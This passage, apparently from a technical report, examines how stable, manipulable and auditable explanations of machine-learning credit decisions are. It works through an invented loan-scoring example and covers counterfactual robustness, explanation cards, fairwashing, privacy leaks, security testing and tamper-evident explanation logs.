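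The average can also understate how many people the problem affects. Perhaps 880 applicants have one clear main reason and 120 have two that are almost equal, so chance decides which comes first. Two runs would then disagree for about half of the 120, which gives the same 60 changes. But chance would determine the main reason in 12 percent of the letters, twice the flip rate. The bank has to run each file more than twice to find these applicants.

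### More samples, averages and fixed seeds

The loan formula needs no sampling, but it can illustrate the effect of sampling. Suppose the software estimates the Shapley values by adding the features in random order, with either feature equally likely to come first. Income gets 0.10 and debt 0.40 when income is added first, and income gets 0.30 and debt 0.20 when debt is added first. Income wrongly ranks above debt if debt comes first in more than three quarters of the sampled orders. With ten orders, this happens in 5.5 percent of runs, so two runs disagree about the main reason about 10 percent of the time. With thirty orders, they disagree about 0.5 percent of the time.

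The bank generally needs four times as many samples to halve the random spread. Averaging ten runs of ten orders reduces the spread here as much as a single run of 100 orders, since both contain the same information.

Taking more samples does not help when two reasons are tied. When the bank explains the decision instead of the score, income and debt each have a Shapley value of exactly 0.5. Any odd number of sampled orders ranks one above the other, and two runs rank them differently half the time, however large that number is. The letter should give them as joint reasons. The same rule makes sense for any two reasons whose values differ by less than the sampling error.

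Averaging does not work for counterfactuals either, since half of each change may get the applicant nothing. The bank should list both options.

A fixed seed reduces the flip rate between runs to zero, and the bank needs one to reproduce a letter later. But if the method wrongly ranks income first for this applicant with that seed, every rerun will repeat the mistake, and another seed would still give a different answer. The bank should vary the seed while testing the method, then fix it before handling any real cases.

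### Small edits to a text

The largest recent test of small changes to text inputs is *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the business software company Workday. They compared six models that sort texts into categories. BERT and RoBERTa are older, fairly small models that read a whole text at once. The other four are versions of Qwen and Llama, much larger models that predict the next word. Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each of three collections: short film-review snippets, news items and full film reviews. They swapped letters, deleted letters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back, each at three levels of severity. This gave 64,800 cases across the six models.

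The researchers explained each label by removing one word at a time and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original label fell. A flip meant that, after the edit, removing a different word caused the largest fall.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate where the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
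| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The last column matters most because it rules out changed labels as the cause. BERT kept its label in 99.2 percent of cases, yet the main reason given for it changed in almost half of them. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their own work on personnel and finance texts, auditors objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

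Flip rates depended heavily on the kind of edit. Deleting words gave flip rates of 83 percent for the two small models and 20 percent for the large ones, while synonyms and translation gave about 2 to 3 percent for both groups. Some of the flips after deletion were unavoidable. The deletion edits removed 5, 10 or 20 percent of the words at random, so up to about 12 percent of these edits removed the top word itself.

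The comparison does not show that the newer type of model is more stable, because the large models have at least 56 times as many parameters as the small ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a stable explanation may be consistently misleading. RoBERTa's label survived practically every edit, but a classifier that makes little use of the text would behave the same way. Accuracy figures would help in interpreting this result, but Zhang and colleagues give none for the six models. Cost is also an obstacle, since they estimate that explaining a text with the largest model costs 636 times as much as with BERT. They also suggest that the AI Act may require the more stable models, but that is an inference.

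### Models that decide alike but explain differently

Two equally accurate models can produce different explanations. Suppose another training run swaps two weights in the loan formula, so that low income alone adds 0.20 and high debt alone adds 0.10. All eight kinds of applicant get the same decisions as before, and the refused applicant still scores 0.70. But her Shapley value for income rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and her value for debt falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The bank can't choose between the models by comparing their decisions, yet the order of the reasons in her letter depends on which one it happened to train.

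Her counterfactuals and her sufficient reason are the same under both models because they depend only on the decisions. A bank that finds many equally good models should therefore prefer explanations of the decision, or report only the reasons the models agree on.

### When an update breaks a promise

The bank told the applicant that she would have got the loan without the high debt, and she spends a year clearing it. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on new customers, and the weight for low income rises from 0.10 to 0.35. She still has a low income and a late payment on file, so her score is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.55. She would have scored 0.30 under the old model, but with the new score the bank refuses her again.

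If she had raised her income instead, she would now score 0.40 and get the loan. But that advice was no safer in advance, because if the weight for debt had risen to 0.35 instead, she would have failed with 0.55 after raising her income. Clearing both the debt and the late payment would have given her 0.45 under the new model, enough for a loan, but advice that stays valid when the model changes usually requires the applicant to change more.

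Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured this trade-off on four data sets, including HELOC, which has 8,291 credit records. They trained five neural networks on each data set and made 200 altered versions of every network. The alterations included new starting weights, resampled or additional training data, a few wrong labels, a different network structure and small random shifts in the weights. They then checked whether counterfactuals for each original network still worked on its altered versions. The table gives some results for HELOC. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical variation.

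| Method | Safeguard against model changes | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) | None | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Random small shifts in the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Every shift in the weights within a fixed range | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Stable scores for similar files | 100.0% | 0.96 |
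| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Almost half of the standard counterfactuals failed, even though the most disruptive alteration changed only 4.9 percent of the networks' predictions on average. A standard counterfactual proposes the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, which puts her just past the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model is enough to get her refused again. BetaRCE avoids this by searching for a change that, with high confidence, at least 90 percent of plausible retrained models would accept. RobX scores slightly altered copies of the proposed file. If the scores are too low or vary too much, it moves the proposal towards a real, safely approved case.

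APΔS seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, but its success on credit data did not carry over to breast cancer data. There, 94 percent of its counterfactuals survived small shifts in the model's weights, but only 11 percent survived retraining from new starting weights. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the small shifts. A bank that buys a method sold as "robust" should therefore ask which changes the supplier tested, and test the method against the kind of update the bank plans to make.

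*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose a point on this trade-off. The user sets the average probability of approval required from a group of plausible models, and can raise it without retraining anything.

None of these results covers everything that can happen to a loan applicant. Kostrzewa and Zięba made all their altered networks from the same data sets, so their benchmark doesn't include a recession or a change of cut-off. It also doesn't measure whether people can act on the advice. The bank could offer more certainty by stating in the letter that it will judge anyone who makes the change within twelve months by the old model. It would then have to make some loans that the new model rates as too risky, so it has a reason to keep the period short.

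### When advice changes the next model

Advice on how to change a decision can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that selects applicants for programming jobs. A master's degree makes people better programmers, while frequent activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, is only a sign that they are good. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, some will use software that produces activity automatically. Activity then becomes a poor sign of skill, so the retrained model gives it little weight and rejects the people who followed the advice.

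König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, such failures have only two possible sources. Either the advice changes an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or the model or the advice uses such effects to decide which action each person should take. In the second case, even advice to get a degree can fail. In one of their constructed examples, 55 percent of people with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. The people it rejects are less able on average, and only 18 percent of them would be qualified after getting a degree. Once these people have degrees and make up a fifth of the training data, only 43 percent of people with a degree are qualified, and the new model rejects all of them.

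König and colleagues also ran simulations, including one based on real college grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals fell by nearly 80 percent in the grades example. The rate for people who had followed advice to change only causes held steady in every setting. But the simulations made effects easier to change than causes, so they show how badly standard counterfactuals can fail, not how often they do.

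They recommend advising people to do only what makes them better qualified. For the invented bank, paying off debt meets this condition, but moving it into a partner's name does not. If many customers moved their debts, low debt would become a weaker sign of a safe borrower, and customers who had paid theirs off would suffer too. To follow this recommendation, however, the bank has to know what causes people to repay, and it may not be able to learn this from its data on past customers.

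### When similar applicants need opposite advice

Sometimes a jump in the explanation is unavoidable. Suppose a lender offers small loans up to €5,000 and secured loans from €15,000, and refuses every request in between. Customers can change their request by at most €6,000. Someone who asks for €8,000 can only be advised to ask for less, and someone who asks for €12,000 can only be advised to ask for more. Between €9,000 and €11,000 either change would work.

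If the advice must also change smoothly with the amount, it has to be zero at some amount between €9,000 and €11,000, because it starts as a reduction and ends as an increase. A customer who asks for that amount gets no useful advice, although two useful changes exist.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove the general result with this kind of argument in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a sufficient improvement whenever one is within the person's reach. Under mild conditions, there are continuous models for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. In their examples, integrated gradients always change smoothly and so sometimes fail to point to a useful change, while nearest counterfactuals always point to one and so sometimes change abruptly.

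The theorem does not apply to models whose accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two accepted cases is also accepted. Linear models are an example, and their explanations can have both properties. The lender's model does not meet this condition because it accepts two separate kinds of loan. Fokkema and colleagues prioritise useful advice over smooth advice when the two conflict, and they suggest giving several options at once. Customers who ask for €9,900 and €10,100 would then both learn that they can go down to €5,000 or up to €15,000. An evaluator who penalises every jump in the advice would push the lender towards vaguer advice.

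### Explanation cards

An organisation can report how stable each explanation is instead of trying to make every one stable. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards for this purpose. The provider of an explanation analyses how the model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained, then states in plain language which conclusions the reader may draw.

For a counterfactual, the card describes two regions of stability, each with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every feature. Here f is a score for which higher is better, and t is the cut-off:

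around the counterfactual: f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

around the input: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + advised change) whenever l < x < u

An applicant who misses the exact counterfactual but ends up anywhere in the region around it still gets the loan. The same change would also work for the other refused applicants in the region around the input. The card also shows whether it is safe to do more than the advice requires.

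Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual with neither region is uninformative in the sense of their earlier theorem, and that adding one region makes it informative. Even a region too small to be useful would satisfy the theorem, so the card has to give the region's size. This is easy with a decision tree, because the questions leading to an end point already contain the region's limits.

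Their loan card for the applicant who should save 100 DM also states that her housing and any other credits make no difference, and that the same advice holds for similar applicants who are under 26.5 and have no checking account. The age limit shows how hard such cards are to write. If she is 26 and needs a year to save the money, she will be over the limit by then, and the card does not say whether the advice will still hold.

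Their other card is for a doctor who wants to understand why a model classified a patient as having heart disease. It shows how the SHAP value for age varies among similar patients, and adds an envelope of two dotted lines:

1. Find the 50 patients in the data who are most similar, and use the range of their values as the region.
2. Plot each patient's SHAP value for age against their age.
3. For each patient, vary only the age, record how the prediction changes, and shift the resulting curve so that it passes through the patient's point on the plot.
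4. Draw the highest and the lowest of these curves at every age.

If the lines are close together, the plot roughly shows how a different age would change the prediction, but the doctor should not read it that way if they are far apart. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose with age while the patient's predicted risk would have fallen, because the SHAP values of other features can change with age too.

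The loan formula gives both results when the region is all eight kinds of applicant and the comparison point is the applicant without problems. For late payment, the two lines coincide at 0 for applicants without one and at 0.10 for applicants with one, so the SHAP value is exactly the effect of a late payment. For income, the lines are at −0.10 and 0 for an adequate income and at 0.10 and 0.30 for a low one. They differ because income interacts with debt.

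The guarantees for SHAP are weaker than those for counterfactuals. One theorem covers regions in which each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature. If the variance not explained by that feature is at most ε for each of d features, a sum of separate curves approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With three features and ε = 0.0004, the root mean squared error is at most 0.06. With twenty features, the bound rises to 0.40, which is too loose to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. The envelope also bounds the changes only for patients in the data, so another patient in the same region could fall outside it. In the heart disease card, that region includes men aged 29 to 62, whom a doctor might not consider similar.

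A card also describes only one version of a model, so the update would have broken the promise to the loan applicant even with a correct card. The bank should therefore state the model version and the date until which it will honour the advice.

Nobody has yet shown that readers understand the cards. Günther and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand with a range than with a single target, but leave a user study of their own cards to future work. The loan card has four paragraphs of conditions, so an applicant may remember only the 100 DM.

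## Protecting explanations from manipulation and leaks

An explanation card is only as reliable as the organisation that fills it in. People who test explanations usually assume that nobody is trying to cheat, but several kinds of people have a reason to do so.

The bank may make a discriminatory model look fair by giving harmless-looking reasons for its decisions, which researchers call fairwashing. Refused applicants then have little to contest. An outsider, such as a broker who files applications for clients, may alter the inputs so that a loan officer sees reassuring reasons beside the score. An insider who can edit the explanation service could remove debt from every attribution, without changing the model, by switching the comparison applicant to someone with high debt. Someone who receives explanations may collect them to copy the model or to learn whose records the bank used to train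 it.

### What research has established

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a discriminatory model can produce innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, as Sarpong and Commey recount. In 2021 they showed that a dishonest developer can also manipulate counterfactual explanations, according to Günther and colleagues. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as seminal the work by Shokri and colleagues showing that explanations can help reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Milli and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model.

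*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. Research from 2026 on selective reporting, discussed below, suggests that a dishonest bank doesn't need to tamper with anything, because it can choose among true explanations.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies on leaks and found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They also note that many studies changed the attacker's technique when they added explanations, so the results do not show how much of the leak the explanations caused. Explanations can also leak information about people who were never in the training data. For example, anyone who knows the loan formula and finds a letter with the values 0.20, 0.30 and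 0.10 can tell that its recipient has a low income, high debt and a late payment.

### Why the explaining party's interests matter

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument against relying on explanations in a dispute. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who may sue it. The developer wants the most informative explanation, whereas the bank would prefer one that nobody can contest.

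This matters more because, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complex model has no unique true reason for its output, only many defensible summaries of its behaviour. The bank picks the explanation method and its settings, the model and the comparison data, and each choice can change the reasons given. On a German credit data set with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. An outsider cannot call the bank's choice wrong, because no standard settles which choice is right.

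They argue that an examiner with access to the model does not need the bank's explanations. She has to query the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it, and if she can query it, she can test it directly for discrimination using data she chooses.

The argument is strong against a bank that offers its explanations as evidence of fairness, but weaker against particular factual claims. One query to the invented model shows whether "Without the high debt you would have got the loan" is true. The bank's freedom lies mainly in choosing which true statements to make. Unlike the examiner, the refused applicant cannot query the model, and she needs a letter to learn which facts in her file to check.

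Bordt and colleagues discussed a draft of the AI Act that lacked Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. Because the Act now includes that right, a bank cannot simply replace its letters with audits. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a legislator who wants to leave the bank no discretion would have to require interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

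### Whether fixed methods and independent access are enough

One safeguard is to fix the explanation method and let an independent auditor rerun it, which leaves the bank less room to pick a convenient explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such an auditor can detect selective reporting.

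In their example, a provider generates ten counterfactuals for each person in a census data set. He claims to report the one with the fewest changes, but avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor has his code, data and random seeds, yet she finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases because he can always report another counterfactual with equally few changes. When she checks 100 cases, she finds eight in which he broke his stated rule. If he instead claims to report the counterfactual closest to the original file, she can catch him within the first ten cases because that rule produces fewer ties.

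General quality scores were little help in detecting selective explanations. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. One run in each pair banned changes to sensitive features, and the other allowed them. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average, so the selective explanations looked better than the honest ones. Differences between random seeds were often larger than the effect of the ban.

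Reproducing an explanation shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not whether the provider tried other procedures first. Suppose the invented bank tests ten procedures on old files and registers the one whose letters mention sex least often. An auditor who reruns the registered procedure will get the same letters as the bank. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standards for each sector that specify the methods, the ranking rules and the choice of seeds.

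Access matters as much as the fixed method. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied what customers or a campaign group could verify by pooling their decisions and explanations. An explanation that describes the model's behaviour for similar people can be checked only against people who are similar enough. Suppose each explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, and the group collects 1,000 letters. For about nine letters in ten, the group will have nobody to compare the recipient with. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can become exorbitant for models with many inputs, and conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model itself. (Their framework covers LIME and Anchors but not SHAP.)

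So the reply succeeds in part. A method fixed by someone else, together with access to the live model, lets an auditor establish whether the letters are true and follow the rules. But the letters still aren't evidence that the model is fair. To assess fairness, the auditor should follow Bordt and colleagues and test the decisions directly.

### Defences against manipulation

**Fixing the method and comparison point before the decision** prevents the bank from choosing reasons after it has seen the file. The bank should deposit the full procedure with an auditor, including the rule for ties, before the first application arrives. Yadav and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment for this purpose. The bank loses flexibility, because it cannot quietly repair a method that turns out to explain some cases badly. It has to register a new version, with a date and a reason, and apply it only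 to later cases.

**Sampling close to real data** makes it harder to hide a model's behaviour. LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model about unrealistic people, and misleading answers about them can go unnoticed because those answers affect no customer. Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping queries close to the real data. As with conditional Shapley values, the reasons then depend on a second model of the data and may include a fact that the scoring model never uses. An auditor may therefore prefer to keep the usual method for letters and check separately how the model treats real files.

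**Having an independent party run the explanations** prevents the bank from choosing the seeds and settings, or which attempts to discard. The party must query the model that makes the real decisions, since the bank could otherwise supply a more presentable one. It can check that it has the right model by comparing its results with decisions that customers have already received. This is expensive and gives another organisation access to the model and to personal data. The party is also less independent if the bank chooses it, pays it and can replace it every year.

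An outsider can also manipulate an explanation by altering the inputs, which none of these measures is meant to prevent. Small changes to an input can radically change an attribution while barely changing the prediction, particularly with neural networks that process images. This is harder to do with a loan application if the bank checks income and debts against payslips and credit records. For images, averaging the explanation over several slightly altered copies can make it more stable, but this takes more computation and may blur important details.

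### Controlling access and limiting detail

The remaining defences are mostly ordinary security measures, and each leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties: nobody can change the model, the explanation settings and the letter texts alone | An insider acting alone | Slower changes, and more staff than a small lender may have | Collusion, or an order from management |
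| Access control: staff see and edit only what their work requires | Theft of stored letters and unauthorised edits | Administration, and slower answers to complaints | Letters that recipients share themselves |
| Query limits: each customer can request only so many explanations | Mass collection through one account | Less chance for honest applicants to explore their options | Collection through many accounts |
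| Coarser output: words or bands instead of exact numbers | Easy recovery of the model's weights | Less detail for the applicant | Whatever the decisions reveal by themselves |

Query limits would do little to protect the invented bank, because five letters with exact scores are enough to recover its formula. Limits can also fail to protect larger models. Oksuz and colleagues note that someone who copies a model from a few counterfactuals can look like an ordinary user or spread the requests over several identities. Limits work better if the bank explains only real applications from people whose identity it has verified.

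Coarser output protects the weights better. If the bank prints bands of 0.25 instead of exact scores, applicants scoring 0.10 and 0.20 fall into the same band, and subtracting their scores no longer gives the weights. The refused applicant still learns that she was above the cut-off, but not whether her score was 0.60 or 0.70.

Adding random noise to explanations has had mixed results. One simple form of noise changed the success of model copying by less than one percentage point in tests that Oksuz and colleagues review. They also report that *DeepLeak* (2026), which combines noise with cutting off extreme values and hiding some of the output, reduced leaks about training data by 46.5 to 95 percent and made explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average. Noise can also make explanations unstable, and someone who requests the same explanation repeatedly can average the noise away.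 The bank should therefore store the first explanation and resend it whenever the same person asks about the same decision.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what is released. The privacy loss ε (epsilon) sets the limit:

probability of a result with her record ≤ e^ε × probability with another record in its place

This must hold for every possible result and every pair of records. A smaller ε gives more protection.

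Suppose the bank calculates its explanations from a confidential file of past customers and releases each one with a privacy loss of 0.1. Under basic composition, the losses from releases that use the same file add up:

20 releases × 0.1 = 2

One release can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, and all twenty together by a factor of at most 7.4. Someone who thought the file was equally likely to contain her record or a particular other person's could become at most 52 percent sure which one it contains after one release, and at most 88 percent sure after twenty. The limits for twenty releases are the same whether one person receives all twenty letters or twenty people compare theirs.

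The added noise makes explanations less accurate. Suppose the file has 1,000 past customers, evenly spread over the eight kinds of applicant, and the bank releases only the refused applicant's Shapley value for income, which is 0.125. Replacing one customer can change this value by at most 0.0003. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.0003 / ε. For one letter with ε = 0.1, that is 0.003. But if the bank wants a total privacy loss of 2 over 1,000 letters, ε can be only 0.002 for each letter, and the average noise rises to 0.15, which is larger than the value itself.

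The bank can avoid this by comparing every applicant with a fictional one who has none of the three problems, so that the comparison doesn't need a real customer's record. It could also train the scoring model with differential privacy. According to Patel and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, explanations calculated only from such a model cause no further loss of privacy for the people in its training data. However, this training can make the model less accurate, and *Explanations Leak* (2026) treats resistance to attacks, accuracy and the quality of explanations as competing aims.

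Neither form of differential privacy protects the formula from copying or hides the applicant's own facts if someone steals her letter. The bank needs access control and encryption for that, and should delete letters once it no longer needs them for complaints.

### How much to tell the applicant

The more exactly a bank explains a refusal, the more it may reveal about its model and its other customers. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes revealing only part of a rule. Suppose a model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. The bank could tell a refused 19-year-old that the model refuses people aged 20 or under with an income below 5,000. This is true but conceals how the model treats older people.

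This protects the company at the applicant's expense. Age is not part of the sufficient reason, but the 19-year-old may reasonably conclude that he should wait two years and apply again. A bank should not protect its model by adding irrelevant conditions to the reasons it gives. It can leave out exact weights and scores and still name the facts that decided the case and the changes that would have reversed the decision.

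The bank sends the refused applicant a letter explaining that it refused her because she has both low income and high debt, and that changing either would have been enough. The letter also shows the facts on file so that she can correct them. The auditor receives the formula, the exact scores and the comparison data under a duty of confidentiality. If the applicant needs more detail to contest the decision, the bank cannot decide alone to keep it secret, because under C-203/22 an authority or court must weigh the interests of both sides.

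Withholding explanations would not make the model safe either. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which people derive explanations from the predictions alone. The bank should therefore weigh only the additional leak against the applicant's need to know:

additional leak = attackers' success with decisions and explanations − success with decisions alone

### An order for security testing

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has separate headings for tests against altered inputs, tests of confidentiality and combined tests in which specialists act as attackers. But it focuses on unauthorised third parties, so a bank could follow it closely and still mislead its own customers. A test plan for explanations also has to cover the bank's own conduct.

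It makes sense to start with faults that are cheap to find and would undermine the later results:

1. **Set the scope.** List the letters, settings, model and data to protect, say what each kind of attacker is assumed to know, and fix the pass marks.
2. **Test permissions.** Use ordinary staff and customer accounts to try to open another person's letter or change the comparison point. Every attempt should fail and trigger an alert.
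3. **Check the connection to the model.** Confirm that the explanation service uses the same model version and inputs as the decision.
4. **Test altered inputs.** Make small changes to test files, and look for cases in which the reasons change but the score hardly does.
5. **Test for selective reporting.** Have an independent party rerun the registered procedure on at least several hundred cases, search for counterfactuals involving sensitive features, and test the decisions directly for discrimination.
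6. **Measure leaks.** Have specialists try to copy the model and identify training records, first with decisions alone and then with explanations too.
7. **Combine the attacks.** Let the specialists use every output together, including scores, letters and the website.

The last step matters because protecting one output may leave another exposed. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, a defence disguised the model's confidence scores but left the explanations unchanged. Attackers using the explanations still scored 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The bank should repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the model, the explanation settings or the format of the letter.

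## Recording explanations and proving how they were made

Security tests cover the bank's system as it is on the day of the test. To answer a complaint from the refused applicant two years later, the bank needs an explanation record from the day of the decision and a way to show that nobody has changed it since.

### The explanation record

The invented bank could fill in the record for her refusal like this. All the entries are invented.

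| Field | Entry for the refused applicant | What the bank cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, or a protected reference to it | Monthly income €1,995, high debt, one late payment; stored in customer file 1042 | Rerun the model or find a wrong fact |
| Preprocessing version | 2.1, which counts an income below €2,000 as low | Show how €1,995 became I = 1 |
| Model version | 3.0, with a copy of the weights | Reproduce the score of 0.70 |
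| Threshold | Refuse at 0.50 or more | Explain why 0.70 led to a refusal |
| Explanation method and settings | Exact Shapley values for the decision; search for single changes that reverse it; software version 1.4 | Repeat the same calculation |
| Comparison data | One fictional applicant with none of the three problems | Interpret the attributions |
| Random seed | None, because the calculation is exact | Repeat a random procedure |
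| Raw result | Income 0.5, debt 0.5, late payment 0; low debt gives 0.30, adequate income 0.40 | Tell a calculation error from a writing error |
| Text delivered | The full letter, sent 3 March, naming low income with high debt | Prove what it told her |
| Human reviewer | Officer 17 compared the debts with the credit report and did not override the score | Show what a person contributed |
| Final decision | Refused, 3 March | Match the explanation to its decision |

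The bank should save the raw result before software rounds it or turns it into sentences. If a language model wrote the letter, the bank should also save the prompt and the model's version. It should finish the record before sending the letter, because a system failure in between could otherwise leave a letter with no record.

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the AI Act's record-keeping duties into four checks. An organisation should have operational logs, version control, a traceable history of its models and data, and rules for retention and deletion. The paper classes all four as controls, which check procedures and safeguards, rather than as tests of how a system behaves. A bank might therefore pass all four even if nobody has ever tried to run its archived models.

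### Replaying an explanation

An auditor can try out the archive by replaying a decision:

1. Load the recorded versions of the model, the preprocessing and the explanation software.
2. Run the applicant's file through them, and compare the score and the decision with the record.
3. Calculate the explanation again with the recorded settings, comparison data and seed, and compare it with the raw result.
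4. Compare every claim in the letter with the raw result.

Replay can fail even if the record is complete. Computers store most decimal numbers inexactly, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit of the sum. Suppose the bank refused only scores above 0.60, and an applicant had a low income and high debt but no late payment. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 comes to 0.6000000000000001, and the bank refuses her. In the order 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10, the sum is 0.6, and she gets the loan. A new version of a software library can change the order, and so can a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel.

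The bank should therefore archive the whole software environment along with the model. It should also decide in advance what counts as a match, for example the same decision, the same reasons, and scores that agree to six decimal places.

A seed works only with the software version that used it, because another version may generate different random numbers from it. Exact methods avoid this problem. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) uses SHAP values to check whether a contractor has anonymised data properly. It uses exact TreeSHAP so that the client and any auditor get the same values from the same data.

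Replay is hardest when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier may change the model without renaming it, or withdraw it. If the bank saved every query and answer, an auditor can still recalculate the attribution from them, but she can't check that the model gave those answers. The bank's contract should require the supplier to keep old versions running for as long as customers can complain.

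### Making changes to the log visible

Replay would not reveal a change to the officer's notes. An employee who hears about the complaint could, for example, change "file not opened" to "debts compared with the credit report". The bank can make such changes detectable with a few standard techniques, each of which addresses a weakness in the one before.

The first step is to hash each record. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a record of any length into 32 bytes. Changing a single letter of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash. But an employee who can edit the record may be able to replace its hash too.

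Chaining the records makes this harder, because each hash then also covers the hash before it:

hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁ followed by recordᵢ)

The employee would also have to recalculate every later hash. To verify the log, software recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. A chain alone does not reveal whether records are missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, detects altered or reordered log entries but not the removal of the most recent ones. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, detects such removals by storing the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file. But that file is on the same computer as the log, so anyone who controls the computer can change both.

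The bank can also sign the latest hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved this version of the log. This stops an employee without the key from passing off an altered log as the approved one, but the bank itself could still rewrite the log and sign it again.

A trusted timestamp prevents the bank from doing so unnoticed. The bank sends the latest hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the date and time. If the bank later rewrites an earlier record, the log will no longer match the timestamped hash. The design in *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling and logging what AI agents do, includes regular timestamps. If the timestamps came from a provider qualified under EU law, the log would also have a legal presumption of integrity. But a timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time,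 and the record may have been false from the start.

To check one record against a chain, the applicant would also need the later records, which concern other customers. A Merkle tree lets her check her record without seeing theirs. The software hashes the records, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the log has four records, A to D, and hers is C. The bank gives her the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. She hashes her own record, combines the result with the hash of D and hashes the pair. She then combines that with the joint hash of A and B, hashes again, and checks that the result equals the timestamped root.

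This inclusion proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of one million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes per hash it takes up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

The bank could still leave a record out of the log altogether. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, addresses this by having logs issue signed timestamps as receipts. Anyone who has seen a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and a log operator's failure to provide one is evidence of a fault. The bank could print a similar receipt on every letter.

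A dishonest bank might also keep two logs and show different roots to different complainants. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a newer draft, has outside parties check the log and add their own signatures. An auditor or a consumer organisation could do this for the bank's log.

### Personal data in a permanent log

Publishing or sharing a hash of someone's file can reveal what the file contains. Nobody can calculate the file from the hash, but anyone can guess the contents, hash the guess and compare. If the file contains only the three facts in the loan formula, eight guesses are enough. Adding a date of birth (about 36,500 possibilities over a century) and an income rounded to the nearest €10 (about 1,000 possibilities) raises the number to roughly 292 million. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second would try them all in half a minute.

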